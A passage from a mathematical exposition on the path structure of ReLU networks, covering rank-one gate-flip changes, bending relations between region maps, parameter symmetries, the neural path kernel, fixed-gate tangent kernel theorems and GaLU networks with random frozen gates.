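The same calculation works for any hidden unit. Let $M$ be the matrix of the collapsed map and $c$ its offset, and suppose that unit $k$ of layer $l$ switches on while all other gates stay the same. In the matrix product, only the $k$-th diagonal entry of $D_l$ changes, from 0 to 1. Everything to the right of that entry computes the unit's pre-activation from the input, and everything to the left carries the unit's value to the outputs. Define

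$$v^\top = \text{row } k \text{ of } W_l D_{l-1} W_{l-1} \cdots D_1 W_1, \qquad u = \text{column } k \text{ of } W_L D_{L-1} \cdots W_{l+1}.$$

The unit's pre-activation is then $v\cdot x + \gamma$, where the constant $\gamma$ comes from the biases, and

$$M_{\text{on}} - M_{\text{off}} = u v^\top, \qquad c_{\text{on}} - c_{\text{off}} = \gamma u .$$

Each entry of $v$ is the sum of the partial paths from one input coordinate to the unit, and each entry of $u$ is the sum of those from the unit to one output. The matrix $uv^\top$ has rank at most one, so all its rows are multiples of $v$. The two affine maps differ by $(v\cdot x + \gamma)\,u$ at an input $x$, which is zero wherever the pre-activation is zero. For $b_2$, we have $v = (-1,3)$ and $u = -1$.

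*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) generalizes this rule. If a unit's slope is $a_-$ on one side of the boundary and $a_+$ on the other, the matrix changes by $(a_+ - a_-)\,uv^\top$. For a ReLU, $a_+ - a_- = 1$. A max-pooling unit that switches from one input to another also changes the matrix by a rank-one amount.

The rank-one rule is a real restriction only when the network has more than one output, since a matrix with a single row can't have rank above one anyway. For an MNIST classifier with ten outputs and 784 inputs, the matrix has 7,840 entries, but the change from one gate flip has only 793 degrees of freedom. The vectors $u$ and $v$ contribute 10 and 784, and we subtract one because multiplying $u$ by a nonzero constant and dividing $v$ by the same constant gives the same change.

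The rank-one form alone does not show path structure, though, because any two affine maps that agree along a flat boundary differ by a rank-one matrix, no matter what computes them. The path values also give the size of the change and trace it to a particular unit.

Sometimes several gates flip at one boundary. From $D$ to $C$, the gate of $a_1$ opens, and so do the gates of $b_1$ and $b_2$, because both units had a pre-activation of exactly zero while the first layer was off. Three gates change, but the map is $(0,0)$ on both sides, so the function has no crease there. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) points out that neighbouring regions can also share a map when an entire layer is off in all of them.

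### How the maps of different regions constrain each other

The same path values appear in the maps of many regions, so these maps cannot vary independently. For example, in a network with one hidden layer and no biases, a unit $k$ with input weights $w_k$ and output weights $u_k$ adds the matrix $V_k = u_k w_k^\top$ to the map of every region where it is on, and nothing to the other maps.

*Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (Finkel, Fu and Wu, 2026) works through a case with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. The pre-activations $x_2$, $x_2 - x_1$ and $-x_1$ are zero on three lines through the origin, which divide the plane into six regions. If we choose the output weights 1, 2 and $-1$, the three units contribute $V_1 = (0,1)$, $V_2 = (-2,2)$ and $V_3 = (1,0)$.

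| Gates | Sum | Map |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $V_1$ | $(0,1)$ |
| 110 | $V_1 + V_2$ | $(-2,3)$ |
| 111 | $V_1 + V_2 + V_3$ | $(-1,3)$ |
| 011 | $V_2 + V_3$ | $(-1,2)$ |
| 001 | $V_3$ | $(1,0)$ |
| 000 | none | $(0,0)$ |

Given the first three maps and the gates, we can work out the other three. The first map is $V_1$, the second minus the first is $V_2$, and the third minus the second is $V_3$. The six maps contain twelve numbers, but only six are free.

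Finkel and colleagues call the equations behind this "bending relations". Opening the first gate changes the map by $(0,1)$ both from 000 to 100 and from 011 to 111. These two crossings are on opposite halves of the same line, so the function must bend by the same amount along both.

Continuity alone doesn't require this. If a continuous function is linear on each of the six regions, we can choose its values freely on the six rays between them, one number per ray. Such a function could bend along one half of a line and not along the other. With the three lines fixed, the network has only three output weights to adjust, and it can't produce a function that bends this way.

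The bending relations are a special case of constraints that Alexandr and Montúfar found a year earlier. For two regions of a network with one hidden layer, the difference between their matrices has rank at most the number of hidden units whose gates differ. In one of their examples, the network has four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, and the two regions have gate patterns 1110 and 0111. Two gates differ, so the difference between the two $4\times 4$ matrices has rank at most two. The two matrices have 32 entries in total, but the pairs that the network can produce form a set of dimension 26.

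Similar constraints hold for combinations of more than two regions. There are infinitely many such combinations, and Alexandr and Montúfar left open which finite selection would be enough. Finkel and colleagues gave an answer for networks with one hidden layer and no biases, provided that no unit has all-zero input weights and no two units have parallel ones. For these networks, every polynomial equation between the maps of the regions follows from three kinds of equation:

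- A given unit's gate changes the map by the same matrix at every boundary where it alone flips.
- This matrix has rank at most one.
- In one region of our choice, the map is the sum of the matrices of the units that are on.

Without the last equation, we could add the same matrix to the maps of all regions without violating the other two.

In deeper networks, the same unit can change the map by different amounts. In the eight-path network, opening the gate of $a_2$ on the way from $C$ to $A$ adds $(3,-3)$ to the map. On the other half of the same line, below the origin, the gate of $a_2$ opens together with that of $b_1$, and the map changes by only $(1,-1)$. The paths through $b_1$ contribute $(1,-1)$ both times, but those through $b_2$ add another $(2,-2)$ only in the first case, because $b_2$ is off in the second. The maps are still linked, but by the values of individual paths instead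 of a single matrix for each unit.

Alexandr and Montúfar extended their constraints to deep networks by counting paths instead of units, but the resulting limits are often too loose to be useful. In one of their examples, the hidden layers have three, two and three units, and the two patterns differ in one first-layer gate. Six paths through the hidden layers pass through that unit, so the path count limits the rank of the difference to six, although a $3\times 3$ matrix cannot have rank above three. The true rank is one, as the rule for a single gate flip implies. A sharper theorem in the same paper uses the rank of the affected group of paths instead of their number, and it gives a limit of one here. This limit can still be too high when gates differ in several layers, as in another example where it is four but the true rank is three.

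A collapsed map alone contains little information about these links. For a single region, the only constraint on the matrix is that its rank can't exceed the number of open gates in the layer with the fewest open gates.

### Different paths for the same function

Active paths and their values are properties of a network, and two networks can compute the same function with different ones. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives a striking example with three hidden units:

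$$f(x) = (x_1 + x_2 - 2)^+ + (-x_1 - 1)^+ + (-x_2 - 1)^+ - 6,$$

$$g(x) = (-x_1 - x_2 + 2)^+ + (x_1 + 1)^+ + (x_2 + 1)^+ - 10.$$

Every pre-activation in $g$ is the negative of the corresponding one in $f$, so away from the boundaries every gate is reversed. At the origin, all the hidden gates of $f$ are off and its output is $-6$. All those of $g$ are on, and its output is $2 + 1 + 1 - 10 = -6$. The two functions also agree at every other input. Since $z^+ - (-z)^+ = z$ for any number $z$, reversing the three units changes the output by the sum of their pre-activations. In this sum $x_1$ and $x_2$ cancel, leaving the constant $-4$, which the different output bias offsets. The same function can therefore have all its hidden units active at the origin or none of them, depending on which network computes it.

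A small change to one of the weights usually stops $x_1$ and $x_2$ from cancelling, which removes this coincidence. Ramakrishnan proves that, with one hidden layer, an arbitrarily small change to any given weights can produce weights that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling of the units. Reordering and rescaling leave the path structure unchanged, apart from the order in which we list the paths. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the exceptions as cases where several units combine into a single linear function.

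With more layers, the ambiguity can survive small changes to the weights. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) lists several ways this happens. In one, two units in neighbouring layers are never on for the same input. When the earlier unit is off, the weight between them multiplies zero, and when the later unit is off, its output is zero whatever it receives. We can usually change that weight slightly without affecting the function. The values of all paths through it change, but those paths are never active, so their values never enter the sum.

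Such ambiguities can arise even in networks without superfluous units. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) construct deep networks from which one can't remove any unit without changing the function, but whose weights can still vary continuously, beyond rescaling, while the function stays the same. This remains true after any small enough change to the weights. They also prove that whenever the input and all hidden layers have a width of at least two, there are networks whose function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling, and that the same holds for all sufficiently similar networks. For these networks, one could in principle recover every active path and its value from the function and the layer widths alone.

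Grigsby and colleagues earlier argued for a narrower version of this positive result, limited to networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Their proof uses a lemma that Ramakrishnan's example contradicts.

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) presents a complete set of transformations that turn one deep ReLU network into another that computes the same function. Some of them span at least three layers, so comparing two networks one layer at a time can miss that they are equivalent. Having the full set doesn't make it easy to describe all the weights that give a particular function. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, which appeared three months later, says that no general description is known for networks with more than one hidden layer.

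How common the ambiguity is depends on the network's shape. Grigsby and colleagues estimated the number of independent directions in which a randomly initialised network's function can change when its weights move slightly. Their results suggest that the probability of having no ambiguity beyond reordering and rescaling falls towards zero as networks get deeper, and rises towards one as width and input dimension grow together.

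## The neural path kernel: comparing inputs by their shared active paths

The neural path kernel of Lakshminarayanan and Singh compares inputs by the active paths they share. Two inputs can have the same collapsed map but share no active path, as in regions (001, 001) and (110, 010) of the seven-region network. A comparison of maps would treat these inputs as alike, but the kernel gives them a similarity of zero.

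### Overlap

The overlap of two inputs is the number of paths that start at a given input coordinate and are active for both. In a fully connected network this number is the same for every coordinate.

The neural path kernel is the inner product of the two inputs' neural path features:

$$H(x,x') = \langle \phi(x), \phi(x')\rangle = \sum_p x_{s(p)}\,x'_{s(p)}\,\operatorname{act}_p(x)\operatorname{act}_p(x').$$

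The product of the two activities is 1 if the path is active for both inputs and 0 otherwise. All paths that start at coordinate $i$ have the same factor $x_i x'_i$, and the number of them that survive is the overlap. Adding up over the coordinates gives

$$H(x,x') = \sum_i x_i x'_i \operatorname{overlap}(x,x') = (x\cdot x')\,\operatorname{overlap}(x,x').$$

For the inputs $A=(2,1)$ and $B=(4,1)$ of the eight-path network, the features are $(2,2,2,2,1,1,1,1)$ and $(4,0,4,0,1,0,1,0)$. Their inner product is $8+8+1+1=18$, which is the dot product 9 times an overlap of 2. The other pairs work the same way:

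| Pair | Dot product | Gates on for both, layer 1 | Gates on for both, layer 2 | Overlap | Neural path kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$ | 9 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| $A$, $C$ | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| $B$, $C$ | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| $D$ with any input | varies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

$C$ has a larger dot product with $B$ than with $A$, but a larger kernel value with $A$, because it shares twice as many active paths with $A$ as with $B$. $C$ and $D$ have the same collapsed map, but the kernel of $C$ with itself is 10 and that of $D$ with itself is 0.

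The weights affect this kernel only through the gates, so an active path counts fully even if its value is tiny. Rescaling a hidden unit doesn't change the kernel, but two networks that compute the same function can have different kernels. In Ramakrishnan's pair of networks with reversed gates, every path from an input is active at the origin in one network, and no path from an input is active there in the other.

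### A product over layers

In the table, the overlap is always the product of the two columns before it. To be active for both inputs, a path must go through a unit in each hidden layer whose gate is on for both, and it can combine any such unit in one layer with any such unit in the next. If $n_l(x,x')$ is the number of these units in layer $l$, then

$$\operatorname{overlap}(x,x') = \prod_{l=1}^{L-1} n_l(x,x').$$

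For the MNIST network with 784 million paths, three counts are therefore enough.

The overlap multiplies the $n_l$ across layers, whereas a simpler comparison that counts shared open gates across the whole network would add them. Suppose there are three hidden layers and each input opens 50 gates in each. A pair that shares 25 open gates in every layer has an overlap of $25^3 = 15{,}625$. A pair that shares 50, 25 and 0 has the same total of 75, but its overlap is zero because the inputs share no active path through the last layer. Multiplication also magnifies small differences. Two inputs that share 90% of their open gates in every layer share 73% of their active paths after three layers and 35% after ten.

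The order of the factors doesn't matter. Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022) state this as a property of the kernel in *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, and tested it by moving whole layers of gates to other positions in a network. The kernel also keeps its information about the gates if the paths carry a constant 1 instead of the input. The dot product then equals the number of input coordinates for every pair of inputs, so only the overlap differs between pairs.

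### Path features and path values in the tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel, which governs how training on one input affects another, contains the same path features. The output is $\sum_p \phi_p(x)\,v_p$, and a small enough change in the weights almost never flips a gate, so the gradient acts only on the path values:

$$\nabla_\theta f(x) = \sum_p \phi_p(x)\,\nabla_\theta v_p .$$

The inner product of two such gradients is a double sum over paths. Let $V$ be the matrix with entries $V_{pq} = \langle \nabla_\theta v_p, \nabla_\theta v_q\rangle$, and let $\Phi$ have the path features of the training inputs as its columns. Then

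$$K(x,x') = \sum_{p,q}\phi_p(x)\,V_{pq}\,\phi_q(x'), \qquad\text{or}\qquad K = \Phi^\top V\,\Phi .$$

$\Phi$ encodes the inputs and the gates. $V$ captures the effect of shared weights. Its entry for two paths is large if they have weights in common and the same change to those weights moves both path values strongly in the same direction. $V$ depends only on the weights, so a linear network with the same weights and no gates would have the same $V$.

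The tangent kernel would equal the neural path kernel if $V$ were the identity, but the two differ in the eight-path network. The tangent kernel of $C$ with itself is 36. Each of $C$'s four active paths crosses three weights of size 1, so the diagonal of $V$ contributes three times the neural path kernel, or 30, and pairs of different paths contribute the other 6. These cross terms can also reverse which of two inputs is more similar to a third. The tangent kernel is 33 for $A$ and $C$ and 39 for $B$ and $C$, whereas the neural path kernel is larger for $A$ and $C$.

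The gates still limit training, whatever $V$ is. Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ is at most the smallest eigenvalue of the neural path kernel's matrix times the largest eigenvalue of $V$. By the training equation $de/dt = -Ke$, a small eigenvalue means that some combination of errors shrinks slowly. This happens, for instance, if two inputs have almost the same path features but different labels. An input with no active path, such as $D$, makes the smallest eigenvalue zero.

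Lakshminarayanan and Singh call $V$ the value tangent kernel, while Lebeurrier and colleagues call the same matrix the "path kernel". Unlike the neural path kernel, it compares paths, not inputs. The name "path kernel" comes from *A Unified Paths Perspective for Pruning at Initialization* (2021), in which Gebhart, Saxena and Schrater wanted to predict how fast a network would train after they removed some of its weights. They estimate this speed from the sum of the diagonal entries of $V$, which they can compute without data. They square all the weights, remove the gates, feed in the all-ones vector, and add up the gradients of the output with respect to the squared weights.

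*Finding Lottery Tickets in Vision Models via Data-driven Spectral Foresight Pruning* (2024) also uses the name, but its pruning method accounts for the other factor too, under the name "path activation matrix". The estimate from $V$ alone counts paths whether or not the data ever activate them.

### Training the values under fixed gates

The two factors are hard to study together because training changes both. Lakshminarayanan and Singh therefore use a deep gated network, in which one network computes the gates for each input and a second network of the same shape, the value network, multiplies its pre-activations by those gates. If the gates are frozen and only the value network trains, $\Phi$ stays constant and only $V$ changes.

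Their main theorem gives the tangent kernel of the value network at the start of training. It assumes:

- The network is fully connected, with $d$ weight matrices and $w$ units in each hidden layer, and the gates are fixed for each input.
- Each weight of the value network is $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal probability, independently of the other weights, with $\sigma = \sigma'/\sqrt{w}$ for a constant $\sigma'$.
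- The value weights are statistically independent of the weights that produce the gates.
- The width $w$ goes to infinity.

Then

$$K(x,x') \;\to\; d\,\sigma^{2(d-1)}\,H(x,x') \;=\; d\,\sigma'^{\,2(d-1)}\,(x\cdot x')\prod_{l=1}^{d-1}\frac{n_l(x,x')}{w}.$$

The second form shows why the limit is finite. The overlap grows with the width, but $\sigma$ shrinks at a matching rate, so each layer contributes the fraction of its gates that are on for both inputs.

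The cross terms average to zero because two different paths that share a weight must use different weights in some other layer. The derivative of each path's value with respect to the shared weight is the product of the path's other $d-1$ weights. Each weight that differs between the paths is positive or negative with equal probability, independently of everything else in the product, so the product of the two derivatives averages to zero. A path paired with itself gives $d$ squared derivatives, each equal to $\sigma^{2(d-1)}$. On average, $V$ is therefore $d\sigma^{2(d-1)}$ times the identity. The value weights' independence from the gates matters in the next step, where we hold $\Phi$ fixed while averaging over those weights.

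This average is exact at any width. If we freeze the gates of the eight-path network at $C$ and replace the weights by random signs, then $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 3$, and the tangent kernel of $C$ with itself is 4, 24, 36 or 56 with equal probability. The average is 30, which is three times the neural path kernel of 10. In a network this small, a single draw can be far from this average. Lakshminarayanan and Singh need infinite width only to remove this scatter, and they bound the kernel's variance by a quantity proportional to $1/w$. Any independent weights with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ would give the same average, not just two-valued ones.

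The theorem also applies to gates learned by a network of finite width. One can copy each gate $m$ times and apply the copies to a value network that is $m$ times as wide. This multiplies each layer's count of shared gates by $m$, and dividing $\sigma^2$ by $m$ cancels the increase exactly.

For the rest of training, Lakshminarayanan and Singh rely on earlier results showing that the tangent kernel of a very wide network barely changes. Training the values then amounts to kernel regression with the neural path kernel. Once the gates are frozen, the final predictions depend on the inputs only through their dot products and overlaps. If all gates are on for every input, the overlap is the same for all pairs, so the predictions vary only with the dot products, as expected for a linear network.

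### What random gates can and cannot do

Lakshminarayanan and Singh used a memorisation task to isolate the contribution of the overlap. They trained a network to reproduce 200 random numbers from the constant input 1. The items differed only in their gates, which the researchers drew at random, each on with probability $\tfrac12$, and then froze.

On average, two different items share a fraction $2^{-(d-1)}$ of one item's active paths, where $d$ is the number of weight matrices. With two weight matrices the fraction is a half, so correcting the output for one item strongly affects the outputs for all the others. The largest eigenvalue of the ideal kernel is then about 200 times the smallest. With eight weight matrices the fraction is below 1%, and the ratio of eigenvalues falls to 2.6. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size and the smallest determines the slowest progress, so the smaller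 ratio at greater depth should speed up training.

In the experiment, training improved with depth only up to a point. At a width of 25, it improved up to depth 8 and then got worse. At a width of 500, it improved up to depth 12, and depths 16 and 20 were worse. The overlap is a product of random counts, so it deviates more from its average as the number of layers grows, and a deeper network needs more width to keep it close.

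Those gates were unrelated to any input. Suppose instead that each gate comes from a random weight vector. For one hidden layer, Dwaraknath, Ergen and Pilanci (2023), in *Fixing the NTK*, calculated the limit of the tangent kernel with normally distributed weights:

$$K(x,x') = \frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}\,(x\cdot x'),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. The fraction in front is the probability that a random gate is on for both, so the kernel has the form that the theorem predicts. It falls from $\tfrac12$ for inputs in the same direction to zero for opposite ones.

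With infinitely many random gates, the overlap between two inputs' active paths depends only on the angle between the inputs, so we can calculate it without looking at the network. Learned gates don't have this restriction, so they can give two images of the same digit many shared paths even if the images have few pixels in common.

Dwaraknath and colleagues compare the tangent kernel, which ignores the labels, with a kernel that uses them. On a training set of $n$ examples, each gate splits the data into those for which it is on and those for which it is off. Every possible split has its own kernel, which equals the dot product of two examples if both are on the "on" side and zero otherwise. The tangent kernel is a weighted sum of these kernels, and the weight of each split is the probability that a random gate produces it. Using the labels to choose the weights instead gives the kernel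 that corresponds to optimal training of the gated network under a penalty on large network weights. The tangent kernel can do no better than this kernel on the training objective. The comparison concerns the training data, so it doesn't by itself show that the better kernel predicts new examples more accurately.

Values can supply some of what fixed gates lack if the network is not infinitely wide. Li and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Globally Gated Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks in which all units share one set of $M$ fixed gates, and every gate has its own set of weights. They averaged over all weights that fit the training data, with a preference for small ones. At infinite width, the resulting kernel is again the dot product times a measure of how well the gates agree, raised to the power of the number of layers. But if the width and the number of training examples grow together,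 the agreement in a network with one hidden layer changes from

$$\frac{1}{M}\,g(x)^\top g(x') \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{1}{M}\,g(x)^\top U g(x'),$$

up to a constant, where $g(x)$ lists the gates and the matrix $U$ depends on the training labels. Some gates then count for more than others.

In one test, each gate responded to only one of five groups of input coordinates, and the function to be learned depended mainly on one group. $U$ gave more weight to the gates for that group. Narrower networks, where this effect is stronger, generalised better, but wider networks did better when all groups mattered equally. Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent showed the same trends. So with frozen gates at realistic widths, training the values can still give more weight to the shared gates that matter, and the neural path kernel alone doesn't describe the result.

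### Convolutions and skip connections

In 2021, Lakshminarayanan and Singh extended the theorem to convolutional networks with one-dimensional inputs that wrap around, so a pattern shifted past one end reappears at the other. After the convolutions, these networks average each channel over all positions (global average pooling).

They bundle the paths that cross the same weights at different positions. A bundle contains one path from each input coordinate, all with the same value, so the output depends only on the sum of their features. Multiplying two such sums pairs every starting coordinate of one input with every starting coordinate of the other. If $x'_{(r)}$ is the input $x'$ shifted by $r$ positions, the kernel is, up to a constant,

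$$\sum_{r}\sum_i x_i\,\big(x'_{(r)}\big)_i\,\operatorname{overlap}_i\big(x,\, x'_{(r)}\big).$$

The overlap now has an index because the number of shared paths can vary with the starting coordinate. The sum runs over all shifts, so shifting $x'$ only reorders the terms. In a fully connected network, the kernel between $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ is zero because their dot product is zero. Here, it equals the kernel of either input with itself.

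The paper calls this rotation invariance, where "rotation" means a circular shift of the coordinates, not turning an image. The invariance depends on the global pooling, because without it later weights could treat each position differently. As the paper acknowledges, this invariance was already known for the tangent kernel. The path version adds the role of the gates. An object in a new position opens the same gates at shifted positions, and the kernel matches them up again.

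Skip connections turn the single product into a sum. Consider a network of $b+2$ blocks in which $b$ of the blocks can be skipped. Each path either goes through a given one of these blocks or around it, so there are $2^b$ combinations, each of which is an ordinary network of its own. With two skip connections, for example, the four sub-networks contain both optional blocks, only the first, only the second, or neither. Every path belongs to exactly one sub-network, so their neural path kernels add up. In the limit, the tangent kernel is

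$$K \to \sum_{J} \beta_J\, H_J, \qquad \beta_J = d_J\,\sigma^{2(d_J-1)},$$

where $J$ runs over the $2^b$ sub-networks and $d_J$ is the number of weights on a path through sub-network $J$. Each term is the fixed-gate theorem for a network of that depth.

In a plain stack of layers, the kernel is zero for two inputs that share no open gates in one layer. With skip connections, the kernel loses only the terms for sub-networks that contain that layer. Lakshminarayanan and Singh think this could explain why Veit and colleagues (2016) could remove single layers from trained residual networks with little loss of accuracy. The parallel is plausible, but the theorem describes an infinitely wide value network before training, while Veit and colleagues removed layers from finite networks after training.

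### Gates and values that share their weights

An ordinary ReLU network violates the theorem's assumption of independence, because the same weights determine both the gates and the values. The effect already appears with one hidden layer, where each unit whose gate is on for both inputs adds $a_j^2\,(x\cdot x') + (w_j\cdot x)(w_j\cdot x')$ to the tangent kernel. The first term comes from training the hidden weights and the second from training the output weights. If $x$ and $x'$ are orthogonal, the first term is zero. If the gates are also independent of $w_j$, the two factors of the second term have opposite signs as often as equal ones, and the term averages to zero. But in a ReLU network, a gate is on only if $w_j\cdot x$ is positive, so when both gates are on, both factors are positive and the average of their product is positive too.

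*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) gives the exact formulas for the averages in a ReLU network with normally distributed weights. With them, we can calculate how much the shared weights add per hidden unit:

$$\frac{\|x\|\,\|x'\|\sin\theta}{2\pi}.$$

For inputs of length 1, the two kernels compare as follows:

| Angle between inputs | Gates independent of values | Ordinary ReLU network |
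|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 120° | −0.17 | −0.03 |
| 180° | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Greater width doesn't remove the difference, since these are already the values for infinitely many units.

At least one kind of ReLU network has a kernel with the simpler form. Dwaraknath and colleagues considered a network with a single hidden layer in which half of the output weights are fixed at $+1$ and half at $-1$, apart from an overall scale. Only the hidden weights are trained, so the second term disappears. The remaining term is the dot product of the inputs times the fraction of shared gates, even though the gates and values still use the same weights.

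A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Lakshminarayanan and Singh's paper objected that the assumption doesn't match how people train ReLU networks, and didn't see how a theorem about "a hypothetical setting" could clarify the importance of gates. The reviewer thought it rather obvious that active sub-networks are fundamental, since they distinguish a ReLU network from a linear one. The theorem was supposed to show exactly how they are fundamental, but it did so only under a strong assumption.

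Lakshminarayanan and Singh answered that activations in very wide networks change by only about $1/\sqrt{w}$ during training, so it is reasonable to treat the gates as fixed, and independent values are then the natural choice. They also found that, with frozen random gates, accuracy did not differ significantly between independent values and values that started from the same weights as the gates. The reviewer was satisfied and raised the paper's score.

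The first part of this answer justifies freezing the gates, but not making them independent of the values. The table shows that independence changes the kernel even when the gates stay fixed. The experimental result is better support, although equal accuracy doesn't imply equal kernels. The objection doesn't apply when one copies the gates from a trained network and draws new random values, as Lakshminarayanan and Singh did in their retraining experiments, because the values are then independent of the gates by construction.

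## One-hidden-layer networks with separate gate and value weights

Separate weights for gates and values change the tangent kernel, even in an infinitely wide network. With one hidden layer, we can also work out how they change the trained network itself. Fiat and colleagues built such networks from gated linear units (GaLUs). A GaLU has one vector $u$ for its gate and another vector $w$ for its value:

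$$g_{w,u}(x) = \mathbf{1}[u\cdot x \ge 0]\,(w\cdot x).$$

When $w = u$, a GaLU unit is a ReLU, so a GaLU network can compute everything that a ReLU network of the same width can. But gradient descent can't train the gate vectors, because tiny changes in $u$ almost never flip a gate. Fiat and colleagues therefore draw the gate vectors at random, freeze them and train only the values.

In this section, $m$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of input coordinates and $k$ the number of hidden units.

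### Linear regression on gated copies of the input

A network of $k$ GaLUs with output weights $a_j$ computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\mathbf{1}[u_j\cdot x \ge 0]\,(w_j\cdot x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[u_j\cdot x \ge 0]\,(v_j\cdot x), \qquad v_j = a_j w_j.$$

The entries of $v_j$ are the values of the $d$ paths through unit $j$. The output is the inner product of two vectors. The first is all the $v_j$ stacked together, and the second is $k$ copies of the input stacked together, with zeros in place of copy $j$ if gate $j$ is off. The second vector is the neural path feature of the input, with the paths listed unit by unit. If only the second of two gates is on at the input $(3,1)$, this feature is $(0,0,3,1)$.

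With the squared loss, training is now linear regression with $m$ equations and $kd$ unknowns. Training $a_j$ and $w_j$ separately makes the problem non-convex, but Fiat and colleagues cite a theorem on linear networks which implies that every local minimum is still a global minimum.

If every gate were on for every example, all $k$ copies would be the same and the network could only fit a linear function. Any additional capacity comes from differences between the gates.

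### How many units memorisation takes

The network can fit any labels exactly if the $m$ stacked inputs are linearly independent. This requires $kd \ge m$, so the network needs at least $m/d$ units. Fiat and colleagues proved that, for examples drawn uniformly from a sphere, a number of random gates proportional to $(m/d)\log m$ is enough with high probability if $m$ is between $d$ and a constant times $d^2$.

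Their proof uses the matrix of inner products between the stacked inputs, which is a sum of $k$ independent random matrices, one for each gate. The average of each random matrix has entries given by the random-gate kernel from the previous section, $\kappa(x,x') = \frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}\,(x\cdot x')$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. For random examples, the smallest eigenvalue of this average is very likely above zero, and with enough gates the sum stays close to its own average.

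The best earlier bound that Fiat and colleagues cite, by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, requires about $m^2/d$ units. They present it as a result for ReLU networks, but their own comparison table lists it under activation functions with bounded derivatives. For 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, $m/d$ is 10 and $m^2/d$ is 10,000, but these figures leave out large constants. The GaLU theorem requires at least $64\pi\,(m/d)\log(m/\delta)$ units, where $\delta$ is part of the permitted probability of failure. With $\delta = 0.1$, that is over 18,000 units for the same data, so the theorem is useful for understanding how the width grows but not for estimating the width needed in practice.

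Later results closed the gap between $m/d$ and $m^2/d$ for networks without separate gates. Daniely (2019), in *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization*, proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can make a two-layer network memorise $m$ random points with $m/d$ hidden units, up to logarithmic factors. Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, showed that ReLU networks with about $4m/d$ units can fit arbitrary real labels. The gap therefore came from the available proofs, not from any advantage of separate weights.

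Fiat and colleagues also considered data in tight clusters, with a different linear function generating the labels in each cluster. The number of units then needs to grow only with the number of clusters, not the number of examples. The clusters must be small enough that random gates are unlikely to separate two members of the same cluster. All members of a cluster then have the same activation pattern, so the network applies the same linear map to them. For ten clusters in 100 dimensions and $\delta = 0.1$, the permitted cluster radius is about a millionth of the radius of the sphere the data lie on.

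### The generalisation bound

To bound the error on new examples, Fiat and colleagues assume that the labels come from a function that can be built from the kernel $\kappa$. Its norm in the kernel's function space, a measure of its complexity, is at most $M$. With high probability, the test error of the trained GaLU network is then at most

$$C\,\frac{2M^2\log^3 m + (2M^2+\sqrt2 M)\log(1/\delta)}{m}$$

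for some constant $C$. Up to logarithms, this falls like $1/m$, while the ReLU bound they compare it with falls like $1/\sqrt m$.

The analysis is simpler because the gates stay fixed during training. Earlier proofs for ReLU networks first had to show that the weights stay close to their random starting values, which requires a width on the order of $m^7$ in the bound the paper cites. The width required by the GaLU bound is smaller, but still far more than $m/d$ units. With the paper's estimates for random data on a sphere and $M$ fixed, it grows like $m^4/d^2$. The memorisation and generalisation results therefore apply to networks of very different sizes.

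### Random fixed gates compared with ReLU

Two theorems relate GaLU networks to ReLU networks. The first concerns a GaLU network and a ReLU network that start with the same gates and output weights. Under the hinge loss, if all outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, the two networks have identical initial gradients with respect to their hidden weights. So if the initial gradient vanishes for one network on some data, it also vanishes for the other. The second theorem covers ReLU networks whose weight vectors all stay within $\varepsilon$ of their random starting values. A GaLU network that uses those starting vectors as gates can match the best such ReLU network up to an extra loss that shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

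Fiat and colleagues also compared the two models in experiments:

| Task | GaLU with random gates | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise random labels to a mean squared error below 0.01 | about $m/d$ units | about $m/d$ units |
| Fit random labels with fewer than $m/d$ units | loss about $1 - kd/m$ | lower loss, but not below $1 - 2kd/m$ |
| Linearly separable data in 100 dimensions | very high test accuracy | visibly higher |
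| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | similar | slightly higher |
| Parity of 100 bits | chance level | chance level |

The loss of $1-kd/m$ agrees with the regression view. The labels have variance 1, and each GaLU contributes $d$ adjustable numbers, enough to remove a fraction $d/m$ of that variance. A ReLU unit also has $d$ hidden weights, but they can change its gate as well as its value. Even so, two GaLUs were enough to match one ReLU unit in this experiment. Fiat and colleagues do not claim that the models are equivalent, and they accept that sharing the weights steers training in a better direction on some problems.

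### Training as a choice from a list of gate patterns

We can find out what the shared vector adds by rewriting ReLU training so that it differs from GaLU training by a set of explicit constraints. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) gives such a form for networks with one hidden layer.

Each possible setting of a single unit's gates across the whole training set is a list of zeros and ones. The papers on this subject call such a list an activation pattern. We call it a gate pattern to avoid confusion with the activation pattern of a single input.

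A unit without a bias has a flat gate boundary through the origin, so only some gate patterns are possible. If the training inputs span $r$ dimensions, their number is at most

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{r-1}\binom{m-1}{i}.$$

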